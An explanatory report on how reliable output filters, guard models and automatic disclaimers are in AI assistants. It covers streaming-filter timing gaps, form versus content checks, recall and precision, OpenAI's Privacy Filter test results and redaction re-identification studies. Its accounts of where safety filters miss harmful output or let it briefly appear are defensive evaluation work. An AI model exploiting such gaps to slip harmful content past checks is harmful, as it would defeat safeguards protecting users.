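# How reliable are output filters and automatic disclaimers as safeguards in AI assistants?

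## What output filters and disclaimers do, and how to judge them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions with a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many products process this text further before anyone relies on it. Software may remove a phone number, block an answer that contains a forbidden phrase, or add a line such as "this is not medical advice" underneath. A post-processing filter is software that inspects a model's answer after generation and may mask, block, change or redirect it. An automatic disclaimer is a warning about an answer's limits that appears without a person deciding that the particular answer needs it.

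Separate safety models of this kind are appealing partly because they are convenient. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, describe them as "plug-and-play" because a company can attach one to almost any language model without retraining it. However, the underlying model still produces the same output as before. Whether the added step lowers the chance of harm, or only makes an answer look safe, depends on what the software checks and what happens after it finds something.

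### From the model to the screen

Suppose a support worker asks an assistant to summarise a call, and the model generates the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." OpenAI (2026) uses this sentence to illustrate its Privacy Filter, a small model that finds personal data. Personal data, or PII (personally identifiable information), is information that identifies a person, alone or combined with other facts. Before the text is displayed, a detector marks the parts that look sensitive, here a name, an address and a phone number. The surrounding system can then mask, remove or replace the marked text, raise an alert, or send the passage to a human reviewer. Privacy Filter only marks the text, and whoever installs it chooses what happens next. If they choose masking, a label such as "private person" replaces Ben Morgan's name. Removing or masking selected information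 is called redaction.

The simplest detectors use pattern matching. A developer writes a rule, usually in a compact notation called a regular expression, and the software flags every string that fits. A rule for groups of three, three and four digits will catch Ben Morgan's phone number when it is written in that format. It will also flag an order number of the same shape, and miss the phone number if the model writes the digits out as words.

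Names have no fixed format, so finding them requires named-entity recognition, software that labels names and places. It learns from annotated examples which words tend to be names and which words tend to appear around them. For example, the words "lives at" suggest that "Ben Morgan" is a person rather than a company.

A language-model classifier assigns a whole passage a label, such as "safe" or "violence". Yu and colleagues trace these classifiers from older, smaller language models such as BERT to current guard models such as the Llama Guard series, which developers make by further training a large language model on safety judgements. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through several classifiers. Products often combine methods. In *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, Amazon Web Services describes a filter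 that pairs a machine-learning detector with regular expressions that customers write for items such as booking numbers.

AWS customers then choose whether the filter blocks the whole answer, masks the sensitive part, or takes no action (detect-only mode). In detect-only mode, the reader still gets Ben Morgan's address even when the filter correctly detects it. The filter also checks only text in the conversation, not what the model passes to other software, so if an assistant uses a tool to save a customer's email address to a file, the address is saved unmasked. AWS adds that its logs of model calls, if the customer has turned them on, keep the original request regardless of what the filter did.

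Timing is a further problem because most assistants stream their answers, showing the words as the model generates them, to spare users a wait. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two bad options for a filter that needs the complete answer. The application can display the text at once and withdraw it if the check fails, by which time the user may have read it, or it can hold everything back until the check finishes. Vendors offer both. OpenAI's guardrail software defaults to the slower mode, and its developer page *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that in the faster one "violative content may briefly appear". In the asynchronous mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, text goes out immediately while the check runs in the background, and masking is unavailable because the server cannot mask a name that is already on someone's screen. In Microsoft's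 equivalent mode, the warning signal arrives within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so the Ben Morgan sentence, which has fewer than sixty, could appear in full before the signal arrives.

One compromise is to check the answer in pieces. The software holds back a short stretch of text, scans it, releases it and moves on. But it has to judge each piece without seeing what follows, so it might block an instruction that begins "to kill a child" before reaching "process in Linux". *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to this missing context: streaming filters block harmless text on sensitive subjects, and they do worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training. Yu and colleagues' system checks one sentence at a time, holding it in a hidden buffer while the model generates the next. It detected 90.5% of unsafe answers within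 two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones.

### Four places for a disclaimer

A disclaimer can enter at four different points, and people who argue about whether assistants "still give disclaimers" are sometimes talking about different ones.

The model may write the disclaimer itself as part of its answer. The wording then varies and may fit the question quite closely, but the disclaimer can become rarer or disappear when the company trains a new version. Alternatively, the application adds a fixed sentence after the answer, either every time or when a classifier labels the topic as health or law. This sentence appears reliably, but it is the same whether the answer is good or bad.

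Some warnings stay permanently in the interface, above or below the chat. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such banners in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The plainest read "This chatbot is AI, not human." Finally, some disclaimers appear in the terms of service, which a user accepts once, when opening an account, and probably does not have on screen when asking about a child's fever. A clause there may matter a good deal in a dispute over who is responsible, but it can hardly affect what the user does with the answer when reading it.

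These differences also affect measurement. A researcher who sends questions directly to a model and searches the replies for warning phrases will find only warnings of the first kind. That count could fall to zero while the consumer product still shows every user a banner, or stay high long after users have stopped reading the warning at the end of each reply.

### Form checks and content checks

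An invented answer to a question about toothache reads: "Take two 500 mg paracetamol tablets every two hours until the pain stops. This is general information, not medical advice."

The answer passes a personal-data filter because it contains no name, address or phone number. It also contains no forbidden words, and it carries the disclaimer required on every health answer. These are form checks, which test surface features such as whether a string looks like a phone number or whether a set phrase is present. But anyone who followed the answer around the clock would take 12 g of paracetamol a day, three times the usual adult maximum of 4 g and enough to cause fatal liver damage.

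A content check tests what the text conveys. For this answer, it would have to identify the drug, dose and interval, calculate the total dose, and compare it with a reliable reference. In other settings, it tests whether a reader could work out who a passage is about, or whether a court case cited in a brief exists and supports the claim.

Whether a check responds to form or to meaning does not depend on how advanced the software is. A large language model that checks whether an answer includes a disclaimer is performing an expensive form check. A classifier that does respond to meaning may respond to the wrong meaning. The sample output in Microsoft's streaming guide, for example, covers hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and a polite answer that gives the wrong dose fits none of these categories. One product can also contain both kinds of check. Databricks, a data and AI company,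 lists personal-data redaction in the same menu as a "hallucination" check that blocks answers which appear to contain fabricated or unverifiable claims. A customer who turns on only the redaction has what the vendor calls a guardrail, but it offers no protection against the toothache answer.

Form checks are suitable when the string itself is harmful, as with a leaked password or a full card number, because the filter mainly has to find the string. When the form is a proxy for something else, they can miss harmful text or remove harmless text. Suppose the toothache answer gave a correct dose and the phone number of a poison control centre. The phone category in AWS's filter covers phone numbers generally, with no exception for public helplines, so masking under that definition would remove the most useful part of the answer.

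### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of the items it should flag that it actually flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that it was right to flag.

Suppose 10 out of 100 answers contain a private phone number, and a filter flags 12 answers, 8 of which contain one. Its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and its precision is 8 out of 12, or about 67%. It missed two phone numbers and removed text from four harmless answers. Either figure alone is easy to inflate. Flagging all 100 answers would give perfect recall but only 10% precision, while flagging only the most blatant case would give perfect precision but only 10% recall. Many detectors have a setting that raises one measure while lowering the other. OpenAI, for example, lets users of Privacy Filter adjust it towards broader redaction or fewer mistaken flags.

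Precision also depends on how common the problem is, so test results are hard to carry over to real use. In the example, the filter wrongly flagged 4 of the 90 harmless answers, a false-positive rate of about 4.4%. If only 10 answers in 10,000 contained a private number, the same filter would still catch 8 of them, but it would also flag about 444 harmless answers, and precision would drop from 67% to under 2%. Nearly all the alerts sent to a human reviewer would then be mistakes, and the reviewer might well start dismissing them without checking.

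Recall is no more stable. Yu and colleagues ran eight guard models on five collections of test answers and recorded how many unsafe answers each caught within the first six sentences. LlamaGuard4-12B caught 91% on one collection, XSTest, and 60% on another, WildGuardTest. WildGuard-7B wrongly flagged under 6% of safe answers on XSTest and 45% on StreamSafe, a collection built by the *SentGuard* team that includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. Comparing models on the same test also shows a tradeoff between the two errors. On BeaverTails, GPT-5.5, used as a guard, caught 93% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged a quarter of the safe ones, while LlamaGuard4-12B caught 79% and wrongly flagged 6%. A vendor that quotes a single accuracy figure therefore omits most of what a buyer needs to know: which texts were tested, how rare the problem was among them, and which of the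 two errors the setting favours.

### When a safeguard is a safety control

A safety control is a measure that someone has shown to lower the chance or severity of a stated harm. Plenty of filters and disclaimers may deserve the name. To find out whether a given one does, it is necessary to know four things about it:

1. Which harm is it meant to prevent?
2. How often does it miss that harm in real use?
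3. What happens when it detects something?
4. Has anyone measured the harm itself, with and without the safeguard?

The first requires a specific harm. "Privacy" is too vague to test, but "a stranger learns a customer's home address from a summary" is specific enough to count. The second requires measuring recall on the product's real texts and users, including people who try to get round the filter. The third distinguishes blocking an answer from logging it. The fourth is the hardest to satisfy, because neither a detection rate nor a count of disclaimers measures harm. Some developers are careful about this. OpenAI, for example, says that Privacy Filter does not guarantee anonymisation or safety.

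The disclaimer in the toothache answer does badly on this test. The application attaches the same sentence to every health answer, so the disclaimer doesn't help identify the ones that could lead to an overdose. As a detector that flags every health answer, it has perfect recall, but its precision is only the share of those answers that are dangerous. If that share is one in a hundred, 99 of every 100 warnings are on answers that didn't need one, and the reader can't tell which answer did. The disclaimer could still do some good by making people more cautious in general, but somebody would have to test whether it does.

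European law has a similar requirement for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the AI Act's provision on risk management, providers must test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand. The order matters because a company that picks its threshold after seeing the results can nearly always find one that it passes.

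### Why a warning ranks low

Occupational safety has dealt with the same question for machines and chemicals, and its answer is a ranking. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, which comes from the US government's institute for occupational safety research, puts five kinds of measure in order of preference:

1. Elimination removes the hazard.
2. Substitution replaces it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from people.
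4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, procedures and the like.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as a respirator, goes on the worker.

OSHA's *Identifying Hazard Control Options*, a worksheet from the US workplace safety regulator, places warnings on the fourth level and lists labels and "computer messages" among its examples.

The worksheet uses the example of a warehouse where a forklift has hit a pedestrian. The employer could redesign the aisles to remove blind corners, replace the forklifts with hand trucks, put barriers between people and vehicles, fit lights and reversing alarms, or hand out high-visibility vests. Next to each option, OSHA lists the new hazards it may create. For the lights and alarms, it lists extra noise, "alarm fatigue", and the failure to warn people who cannot hear or see them.

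The ranking reflects how much each measure depends on people. According to CDC, the top three levels work better because they control exposure "without significant human interaction". Consumer product safety uses a shorter list, with safe design first, then guards, then information for the user. Poston (2020), in *Guidance on the Application of Human Factors to Consumer Products*, a document for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff and Health Canada, explains this order by how each measure can fail. A safe design is likely to stay safe, but a guard can break or someone can get round it, and a user may not follow the information. Poston adds that information should never replace an available safer design. The experimental evidence on chatbots so far is consistent with this order. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warnings changed people's opinions of a flattering chatbot more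 than their choices.

The ranking also applies roughly to safeguards in AI assistants. An assistant with no access to customer records cannot leak them, which is elimination. A filter that blocks an answer before display resembles a machine guard because it needs nothing from the user, though it can fail and people can get round it. The same filter in asynchronous mode is closer to an alarm, because it acts after the text has reached the reader, so changing one configuration setting can move a product down the ranking. Disclaimers are warnings. OSHA tells employers to rate a severe hazard as high-risk if the only controls are procedural and low on the hierarchy. By that rule, a company whose only defence against the toothache answer is a disclaimer still has a high risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* follows the same sequence for high-risk AI: designing the risk out as far as is technically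 feasible, controlling what remains, and providing information.

The hierarchy describes what tends to work and doesn't measure how well a particular device works. A guard with a recall of 20% may protect fewer people than a good warning, such as one that appears only when an answer's daily dose exceeds the maximum and gives both figures. That warning would be good mostly because it depends on a content check. OSHA also advises employers to combine levels. Controls at the top of the list can also cause harm. In the warehouse, keeping pedestrians out of one area may send them through another dangerous one, and an assistant that refuses every question about doses leaves the parent of a feverish child to guess.

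## OpenAI's Privacy Filter: what a personal-data detector catches and misses

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026 as a free download that companies may modify and use commercially. It is small for a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), of which it uses about 50 million for any one token. It can therefore run on a laptop or in a web browser, so a hospital can mask the names in a note before the note leaves the building. OpenAI published detailed test results with the model, including some unflattering ones, and outside researchers have since tested it on other texts. Its scores vary greatly from one kind of text to another.

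### How the model marks a text

The developers started from a text-generating model similar in design to OpenAI's gpt-oss models and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that assigns labels. They also let the model use the words after a token, not just those before it, which helps with a sentence such as "442 222 47571 is my home landline number," where the words that identify the number come after it.

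Privacy Filter uses eight labels: private person, private address, private email, private phone, private web address, private date, account number, and secret (a password or access key). Everything else counts as background. For the "private" labels, checking the format of the text isn't enough. The phone label, for example, covers only numbers associated with a private person, so the model has to use the surrounding words to distinguish Ben Morgan's number, which it should mask, from a poison control centre's, which it should leave alone.

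For each token, the model produces 33 probabilities: one for background and four for each label, because a token can begin an item, continue it, end it or be the whole of it. Privacy Filter then uses a decoder, a procedure that compares whole sequences of labels and picks the one with the highest total score. Suppose that in "123 456 7890" the model assigns high probabilities to "123" beginning a phone number and "7890" ending one, but rates background as slightly more likely for "456". Choosing the most likely option for each token separately would leave "456" in the text. The decoder would probably mark the entire number, because it rules out impossible sequences, such as an item that ends without having begun.

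The setting that trades precision for recall adjusts six numbers in the same decoder, which raise or lower the score for moves such as starting an item, continuing it or leaving text unmarked. Lowering the score for leaving text unmarked makes the decoder mark more and longer stretches, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. The setting cannot add to the model's eight labels, so a company that also wants to mask employers' names has to train the model further on its own labelled examples (fine-tuning).

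### The headline score

On PII-Masking-300k, a large collection of synthetic texts with labelled personal data, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94. OpenAI did not train the model on any of these texts. Still, the recall is an overall figure for this collection, so it doesn't give the chance that the filter will catch a particular person's address.

The figure counts tokens, so a filter that masks the street but leaves the house number gets partial credit. F1, which combines precision and recall, was 0.96 when OpenAI counted tokens and 0.926 when it counted whole items. The test also left out categories in the collection that match none of the model's eight labels, so the recall covers only the kinds of data the model was built to find.

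OpenAI published a second, corrected set of figures because some of the collection's labels were wrong. When Privacy Filter flagged something that the collection had not labelled, another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the label was missing. OpenAI excluded about 10,000 such items from the count, after human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the judgements they checked. It also tried this for items that Privacy Filter had missed, but reviewers agreed with only 85% of those judgements, so it made no correction for those items. The correction therefore raised precision to 0.968 but hardly changed recall.

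For passwords and keys in software code, token recall was almost as high, at 0.965, but a quarter of the flagged tokens were not secrets.

### Missing and distant clues

OpenAI also built tests to measure how much the model relies on context. Each example contained one personal item. A clue such as "this is my home landline number" came before the item in about a third of the examples and after it in another third, and the rest had no clue. The table gives recall.

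| Item | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Person's name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Password or key | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Postal address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All items | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

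An email address is recognisable anywhere by its form, but a phone number with no clue in the surrounding text is only a string of digits, and the model missed two out of three of these. It did badly on postal addresses even when the sentence made clear that they were addresses.

The test without clues is harsh, since even a careful person couldn't say for certain what "442 222 47571" is. But bare strings are common in spreadsheets, form fields and short chat replies. If a company submits each chat message to the filter separately, the filter also can't use the question "What's your number?" to interpret the answer. A streaming filter that releases text in short pieces has the same problem when the clue comes after the number.

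Another test put the clue much further away. A user says that "marigold" will stand for a utility account number, talks about other things for a long time, and finally writes that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. Recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the training data contained few such examples, but the model's design probably also limits how far away a clue can be. The model has eight layers, or rounds of processing, and in each round a token can draw on the 128 tokens on either side of it. If every layer works this way, as the model card suggests, a clue can affect labels at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens away, well under a thousand English words. A definition on the first page could therefore not affect how the model labels a number on the tenth, even though the model accepts documents of 128,000 tokens.

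Recall also tends to drop when someone writes an item in an odd format, for example with the digits as words.

### Other languages

Across the six Western European languages in PII-Masking-300k, recall ranged from 0.937 in Dutch to 0.969 in French. These figures appear to count whole items, so they are not comparable with the 0.98. On similar synthetic texts in 13 other languages, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese.

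English's lead was wider when OpenAI repeated the clue-first test in 11 of these languages. Recall ranged from 0.715 in Turkish to 0.821 in Korean, compared with 0.956 in English. But the model card's other table lists 0.863 for what seems to be the same English test, with the same 1,181 examples, and the card doesn't explain the difference. If 0.863 is correct, English's lead is much smaller.

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and found a far steeper drop. For people's names in encyclopedic and news text, F1 was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Low scores are partly expected because such text names many public figures, whom OpenAI intended the model to leave unmasked, but this does not explain why scores were so much lower in Ukrainian than in English.

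### When the filter and the test disagree about what is private

SPY is a synthetic dataset of legal questions and medical consultations. Before any fine-tuning, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.795 and a precision of 0.414 on it, so 59% of the tokens it flagged counted as mistakes.

Many of the false alarms were mistakes only under the dataset's own rule. SPY labels only information about the person asking the question. If a woman asks about her mother's medication and the filter masks both their names, her own name counts as a hit and her mother's as a false alarm, though a clinic would probably want both masked. Recall was lower because SPY contains unusual kinds of account number that the model often failed to recognise.

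Fine-tuning on a small share of the training examples closed most of the gap. With 1% of them, precision rose to 0.888 and recall to 0.871, and with 10% they reached 0.963 and 0.960. Uppala had less success with another model, XLM-RoBERTa, whose F1 was only 0.477 after training on all the available medical examples, so a company can't assume that a small labelled sample will be enough.

A higher score on SPY doesn't necessarily mean better protection, either. To reach 96% precision, the model had to learn to leave the mother's name in the text. Precision and recall measure agreement with a particular labelling policy, so a buyer has to check whether that policy matches its own.

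### Tests on clinical notes

OpenAI reissued the model card in August 2026 with the same figures and no new model, so the outside tests all apply to the April version. The most discouraging results come from tests on medical records.

In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested Privacy Filter at its default setting on hospital notes in which realistic fakes had replaced the original identifiers. The filter found 33% of the 889 identifiers in a set of nursing notes and 29% of those in discharge summaries, even though the scoring counted any overlap as a success. On short synthetic clinical queries, it found 70%. A rule-based program from 2008, called deid, found 97% in the nursing notes. Its developers had built it using those notes, which gave it an advantage, but it still found 96% without the lists of names and places they had compiled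 for the notes.

The results on Dutch notes were better. In *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification*, Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026) measured the share of identifying characters that each system removed. Privacy Filter removed 72% in real hospital notes and 67% in notes from a general practice. It had some help from the team's own clean-up software, which also supplied the names of known patients and staff. On two synthetic English collections, it removed 96% and 63%. Burkin tested the same queries as the second collection and found a similar character-level figure of 65%.

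Both studies introduce a rival tool, and both used Privacy Filter without the fine-tuning that OpenAI recommends for such text. As with SPY, some of the misses also result from different definitions of personal data. Burkin counted identifiers under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, whose list is broader than the filter's eight labels. None of those labels covers a hospital's name, for example. Such misses are weaker evidence that the model performs badly, but they can still expose a patient whose hospital and admission date remain in the text.

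Perfect recall may be an unrealistic standard, since people also miss identifying details. In the Dutch hospital test, the two physicians who annotated the notes each found between 98% and 99% of the identifying characters, measured against an answer key they had agreed on together.

Outside medicine, the results are mixed. Uppala counted only detections with exact boundaries and measured the filter's recall at 0.84 on English customer-support text and 0.49 on financial documents. On average, emails and phone numbers were the easiest to detect and people's names the hardest, although names were among the easiest in OpenAI's own clue tests. The filter scored 0.58 out of 1 on *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of longer and more realistic documents.

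### From one identifier to a whole document

Recall is the share of individual identifiers a filter catches, but a company usually wants to know whether a whole document is safe to release. Suppose a document contains 20 identifiers and the filter catches each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about one in three such documents would still contain at least one identifier.

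The Stanford clinical notes in *TIDE 2.0* (2026) contain 7.4 identifiers on average, while the general-practice notes that Hellemans and colleagues used contain about 40. The table shows how often a filter would catch every identifier in a document under the same assumptions. The bottom row uses Privacy Filter's overall recall when a clue comes before the identifier.

| Recall per identifier | 7 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 40 identifiers |
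|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 98% | 87% | 67% | 45% |
| 86.3% | 36% | 5% | 0.3% |

To clean 95% of the 20-identifier documents, a filter would need a recall of about 99.7%.

The calculation treats all identifiers as equally easy to catch, but the clue tests showed that some are harder to catch than others. It also applies the 98% figure to whole identifiers, although OpenAI measured it on tokens. Finally, it assumes that misses are independent, when they probably cluster. A filter that fails to recognise an uncommon surname may well miss it every time it appears.

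With 20 identifiers per document and 98% recall, the filter misses an average of 0.4 identifiers per document, however the misses are distributed. If no document has more than one miss, 60% of documents are clean. If the misses are all concentrated in the same few documents, 98% are clean and the other 2% keep all 20 identifiers. The 67% estimate, which assumes independent misses, is therefore near the pessimistic end of the range. With clustering, fewer documents would leak identifiers, but each would leak more of them.

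The whole-document figure is the right one to look at because the same personal detail can appear several times. If a surname appears ten times and the filter masks it nine times, its recall on that name is 90%, but the reader can still read the surname.

### Adding a second filter

Suppose a company runs two filters and masks whatever either one flags. An identifier stays visible only if both filters miss it. If each has a recall of 98% and their misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%, and a document with 20 identifiers has all of them masked about 99% of the time.

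Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the second filter performs as well on the items the first one missed as on everything else. If both filters miss the same uncommon surnames, as would happen if Privacy Filter were run twice on the same text at the same setting, the second filter adds nothing and the figure stays at 67%.

In Burkin's measurements, a real pair of detectors fell between these extremes. On 844 identifiers in nursing notes, a general language model had a recall of 95.6%, and a name-recognition model trained on clinical text had 87.0%. If their misses had been independent, their combined recall would have been 99.4%, with about 5 identifiers missed. It was actually 98.7%, with about 11 missed. The name-recognition model caught only about 70% of the identifiers the language model missed, presumably because an identifier that is hard for one detector tends to be hard for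 another. Adding it was still well worthwhile, since it reduced the number of missed identifiers from about 37 to 11.

Most of that gain came from place names, which the clinical model had learned to recognise and the language model often missed. This suggests combining detectors that work differently. The US government's National Design Studio took this approach in Rampart, a filter that removes personal data in the browser before a chatbot receives the message. Fixed rules catch social security and other ID numbers, and a small language model catches names and street addresses (Groot and Coristine, 2026, *Introducing Rampart*). But adding a different method doesn't always help, since recall stayed at 98.7% when Burkin added pattern-matching rules to the two detectors.

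The arithmetic also assumes that the second filter can only add masks. If it can remove them too, it may remove correct ones that the first filter added. Burkin asked the language model to review its own detections and drop any that were not identifiers. Precision rose by about 3 percentage points, but recall fell by almost 25 because the model dropped a quarter of the real identifiers it had found.

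### What over-redaction costs

Masking everything that either filter flags also combines their false alarms. In Burkin's test, the language model's precision was 88% alone and fell to 57% when the clinical model was added, so over 40% of the combined flags were wrong.

In the sample email in OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter, Maya Chen writes to Jordan about a product launch. The filter masks both names and Chen's email address and phone number, but it also masks the project file number and the launch date, so readers of the masked version can't tell when the launch is. The model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, which a company's launch date does not obviously do.

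In medical text, the losses can be more serious. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) includes a test of a general name-recognition tool, combined with pattern matching, on notes about children with cancer. About two-thirds of what it flagged was not personal data, because the tool mistook medications, diagnoses and body parts for names. Privacy Filter had a similar problem in the Dutch general practice, where it removed more than 11% of the text that identified no one, compared with 0.6% in the hospital notes.

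The general-practice result also shows a limit of the precision and recall setting. The filter removed a ninth of the harmless text and still left a third of the identifying characters. Changing the setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it can't correct a model that makes both because the text is unlike its training data, though fine-tuning might.

Researchers in this field usually consider a miss worse than an unnecessary mask, since a miss may expose a patient, while an unnecessary mask only makes the data less useful. That ranking is sensible for a research archive. But somebody may act on an assistant's answer, and masking the drug name or appointment date in an instruction could also cause harm.

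How much useful information redaction removes depends partly on what replaces the text. Hellemans and colleagues' software moves all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, so a researcher can still see that a fever began three days after an operation. It also keeps a baby's age in finer units than an adult's, because "0 years old" would be useless to a paediatrician. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested redaction under 187 security policies and found that more advanced language models removed more of the sensitive content but still had trouble preserving the rest.

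### The case for an imperfect layer

OpenAI does not guarantee that Privacy Filter will provide anonymisation, compliance or safety. It recommends using the filter as one of several layers of protection, testing it on the kind of text the customer handles, and keeping human review for sensitive material such as medical, legal and financial records.

A hospital that wanted to confirm the 99.7% recall from the earlier calculation would need to test the filter on over 1,000 hand-labelled identifiers from its own notes, without a single miss. By a standard rule of thumb, if the filter misses none of *n* labelled identifiers, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 3 divided by *n*.

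A filter that falls well short of this can still be worth running, because the alternative is often no filter. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, September 2026) reported that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the chats can include sensitive personal information. If a filter removed 80% of the names and phone numbers before a reviewer opened a chat, the reviewer would learn much less about most users. The same is true of support logs, which many employees can search but few need to read with the names included. In such cases, the harm grows roughly with the number of identifiers people see, so removing any of them helps.

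In published court files or patient records shared with outsiders, one missed name can identify the person, and someone may be searching for it. A recall of 80%, or even 98%, is much less reassuring in these cases, and the whole-document figure is the one that matters.

The strongest objection to an imperfect filter is that it may lead people to share more text. OpenAI lists over-reliance among the risks. Suppose a company used to share 20 unfiltered notes a year with a contractor, each containing 20 identifiers. It installs a filter with 98% recall, decides that sharing is now safe, and sends 1,000 such notes a year instead. The contractor still receives 400 identifiers, but they may now belong to far more people.

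## Redacted text that still reveals its subject: three studies

Suppose a clinic on a small island sends a researcher this note: "The patient is a retired ferry captain and the island's only beekeeper. She has been drinking heavily since her twin brother drowned, and does not want her daughter, the head teacher, to find out." Most people on the island would know who the patient is from the first sentence, although the note contains no name, date, address or number. None of Privacy Filter's eight labels applies to it, so even a perfect detector with those labels would leave it unchanged.

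Some of these details reveal far more than others. Suppose the island has 2,000 residents. "She" leaves about 1,000 candidates, "retired" perhaps 250, and "the island's only beekeeper" leaves one. A filter that masked everything except that last phrase would have high recall but would not protect her. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of 12 anonymisation tools, warns that a tool can reach high recall by removing common attributes, such as gender or a home in a populous area, and still miss rare ones, such as a date of birth or a home in a small town.

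The note also exposes the daughter, although she isn't the patient. Real documents typically describe more than one person. The 675 legal and online texts in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) describe 1,712 people, or about 2.5 per text.

Three research groups have tried to measure how much redacted text still reveals about its subject. They define the problem too differently for their scores to be compared, and one score is easy to misread.

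### Finding a record from three facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, imagined an attacker who has a collection of redacted records and already knows a few things about one person in it, perhaps from social media or from living next door. They used two collections, patient descriptions from US medical licensing exam questions (MedQA) and real conversations between users and ChatGPT (WildChat).

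A language model first splits each original record into single-fact claims. The researchers pick three at random to represent what the attacker knows, and the model rewords them so that the attacker can't search for a matching phrase. For the island note, the three might be that the patient keeps bees, used to run a ferry and has lost a brother. In the linking step, search software looks for each fact separately among the redacted records, comparing meaning rather than wording. The record that matches the most facts becomes the attacker's guess.

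A language model then compares that guess with the person's original record, claim by claim, and rates whether the guess contains the same information, similar information or nothing on the subject. If the guess mentions heavy drinking, that claim counts as fully leaked, and if it mentions only "a health problem", the claim counts as half leaked. The average over all claims gives the share of the information that the attacker recovers.

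After Microsoft's Azure tool removed the personal data, the attacker still recovered 74% of the information in each of the two collections. The table shows the results for MedQA. To measure how useful each version of a record remained, Xin and colleagues had a language model answer the exam question that came with the record. Another model rated the text's coherence from 1 to 5.

| Version of the record | Information recovered | Exam questions answered correctly | Coherence |
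|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85% | 69% | 3.79 |
| Azure's PII remover | 74% | 67% | 3.27 |
| Three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% | 3.05 |
| Synthetic records, no noise | 48% | 61% | 3.48 |
| Synthetic records, least noise | 10% | 42% | 2.23 |
| Synthetic records, most noise | 8% | 41% | 2.04 |
| No record at all | – | 44% | – |

### What the 74% counts

The attacker recovered only 85% of the information even from untouched records, partly because the linking step sometimes picked the wrong record. From that baseline, Azure's tool reduced the leak by only 11 percentage points, which looks like a poor result for a commercial product.

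But the MedQA texts are exam vignettes about invented patients, and they contain few names, phone numbers or addresses for a PII remover to find. Most of the claims are about symptoms, test results and medical history, which such a tool is supposed to leave in place so that the record remains useful. On another measure in the same study, the tool removed 99% of the personal data. That figure is somewhat circular, since the study used Azure's own detector to define what counted as personal data, but it suggests that the tool did most of what it was designed to do. So the 74% is neither the share of patients an attacker could identify nor the share of personal data the tool missed.

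It also includes information the attacker had from the start. The three known facts alone reveal 20% of the average MedQA record and 35% of the average WildChat conversation.

The linking step's success rate is a better guide to re-identification. It found the right record for 92% of the untouched MedQA records and 79% of the redacted ones. This rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Some of the randomly chosen facts, such as hormone levels, are ones a neighbour is unlikely to have heard about. Linking succeeded for 62% of the redacted records when Xin and colleagues gave the attacker the first three claims in each record, which are often the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and for 82% when they gave the last three, which are often laboratory results. The 62% is probably closest to what an acquaintance could achieve if they knew the patient was in the collection, and it is still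 much too high for a hospital that wants to publish its records.

The objection about exam texts only partly applies to the WildChat results, because real people wrote those conversations. Linking succeeded for 82% of them after redaction. But the leakage score has the same weakness there, because it counts everything a user mentioned, not just what they would want to hide.

A test on real emails avoids this weakness by focusing on one person. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, ran four off-the-shelf PII tools on 1,841 emails that mention Ken Lay, the former chairman of the energy company Enron. They set the tools to remove everything their detectors flagged. Three left Lay's name in at least one email. For the fourth, Google's Cloud DLP, the worst case they found involved emails that no longer contained his name but still contained facts that identified him.

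### What noise gained and cost

Xin and colleagues made the synthetic records in the table by training a small language model on the whole collection and having it write new records, rather than editing each existing one. When the synthetic records had no further protection, the attacker still recovered 48% of the information, about as much as after GPT-4o's rewriting.

They then added differential privacy, which uses calibrated random noise to limit how much any one person's data can affect a result. Here, the training procedure capped each record's influence and added noise to every update of the model. Roughly, including a particular patient's record can make any outcome at most *e*^ε times as likely, where epsilon (ε) is a number that sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 3, the strictest setting in the study, that factor is about 20. At ε = 1,024, the loosest, it has 445 digits,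 so the guarantee is meaningless in practice.

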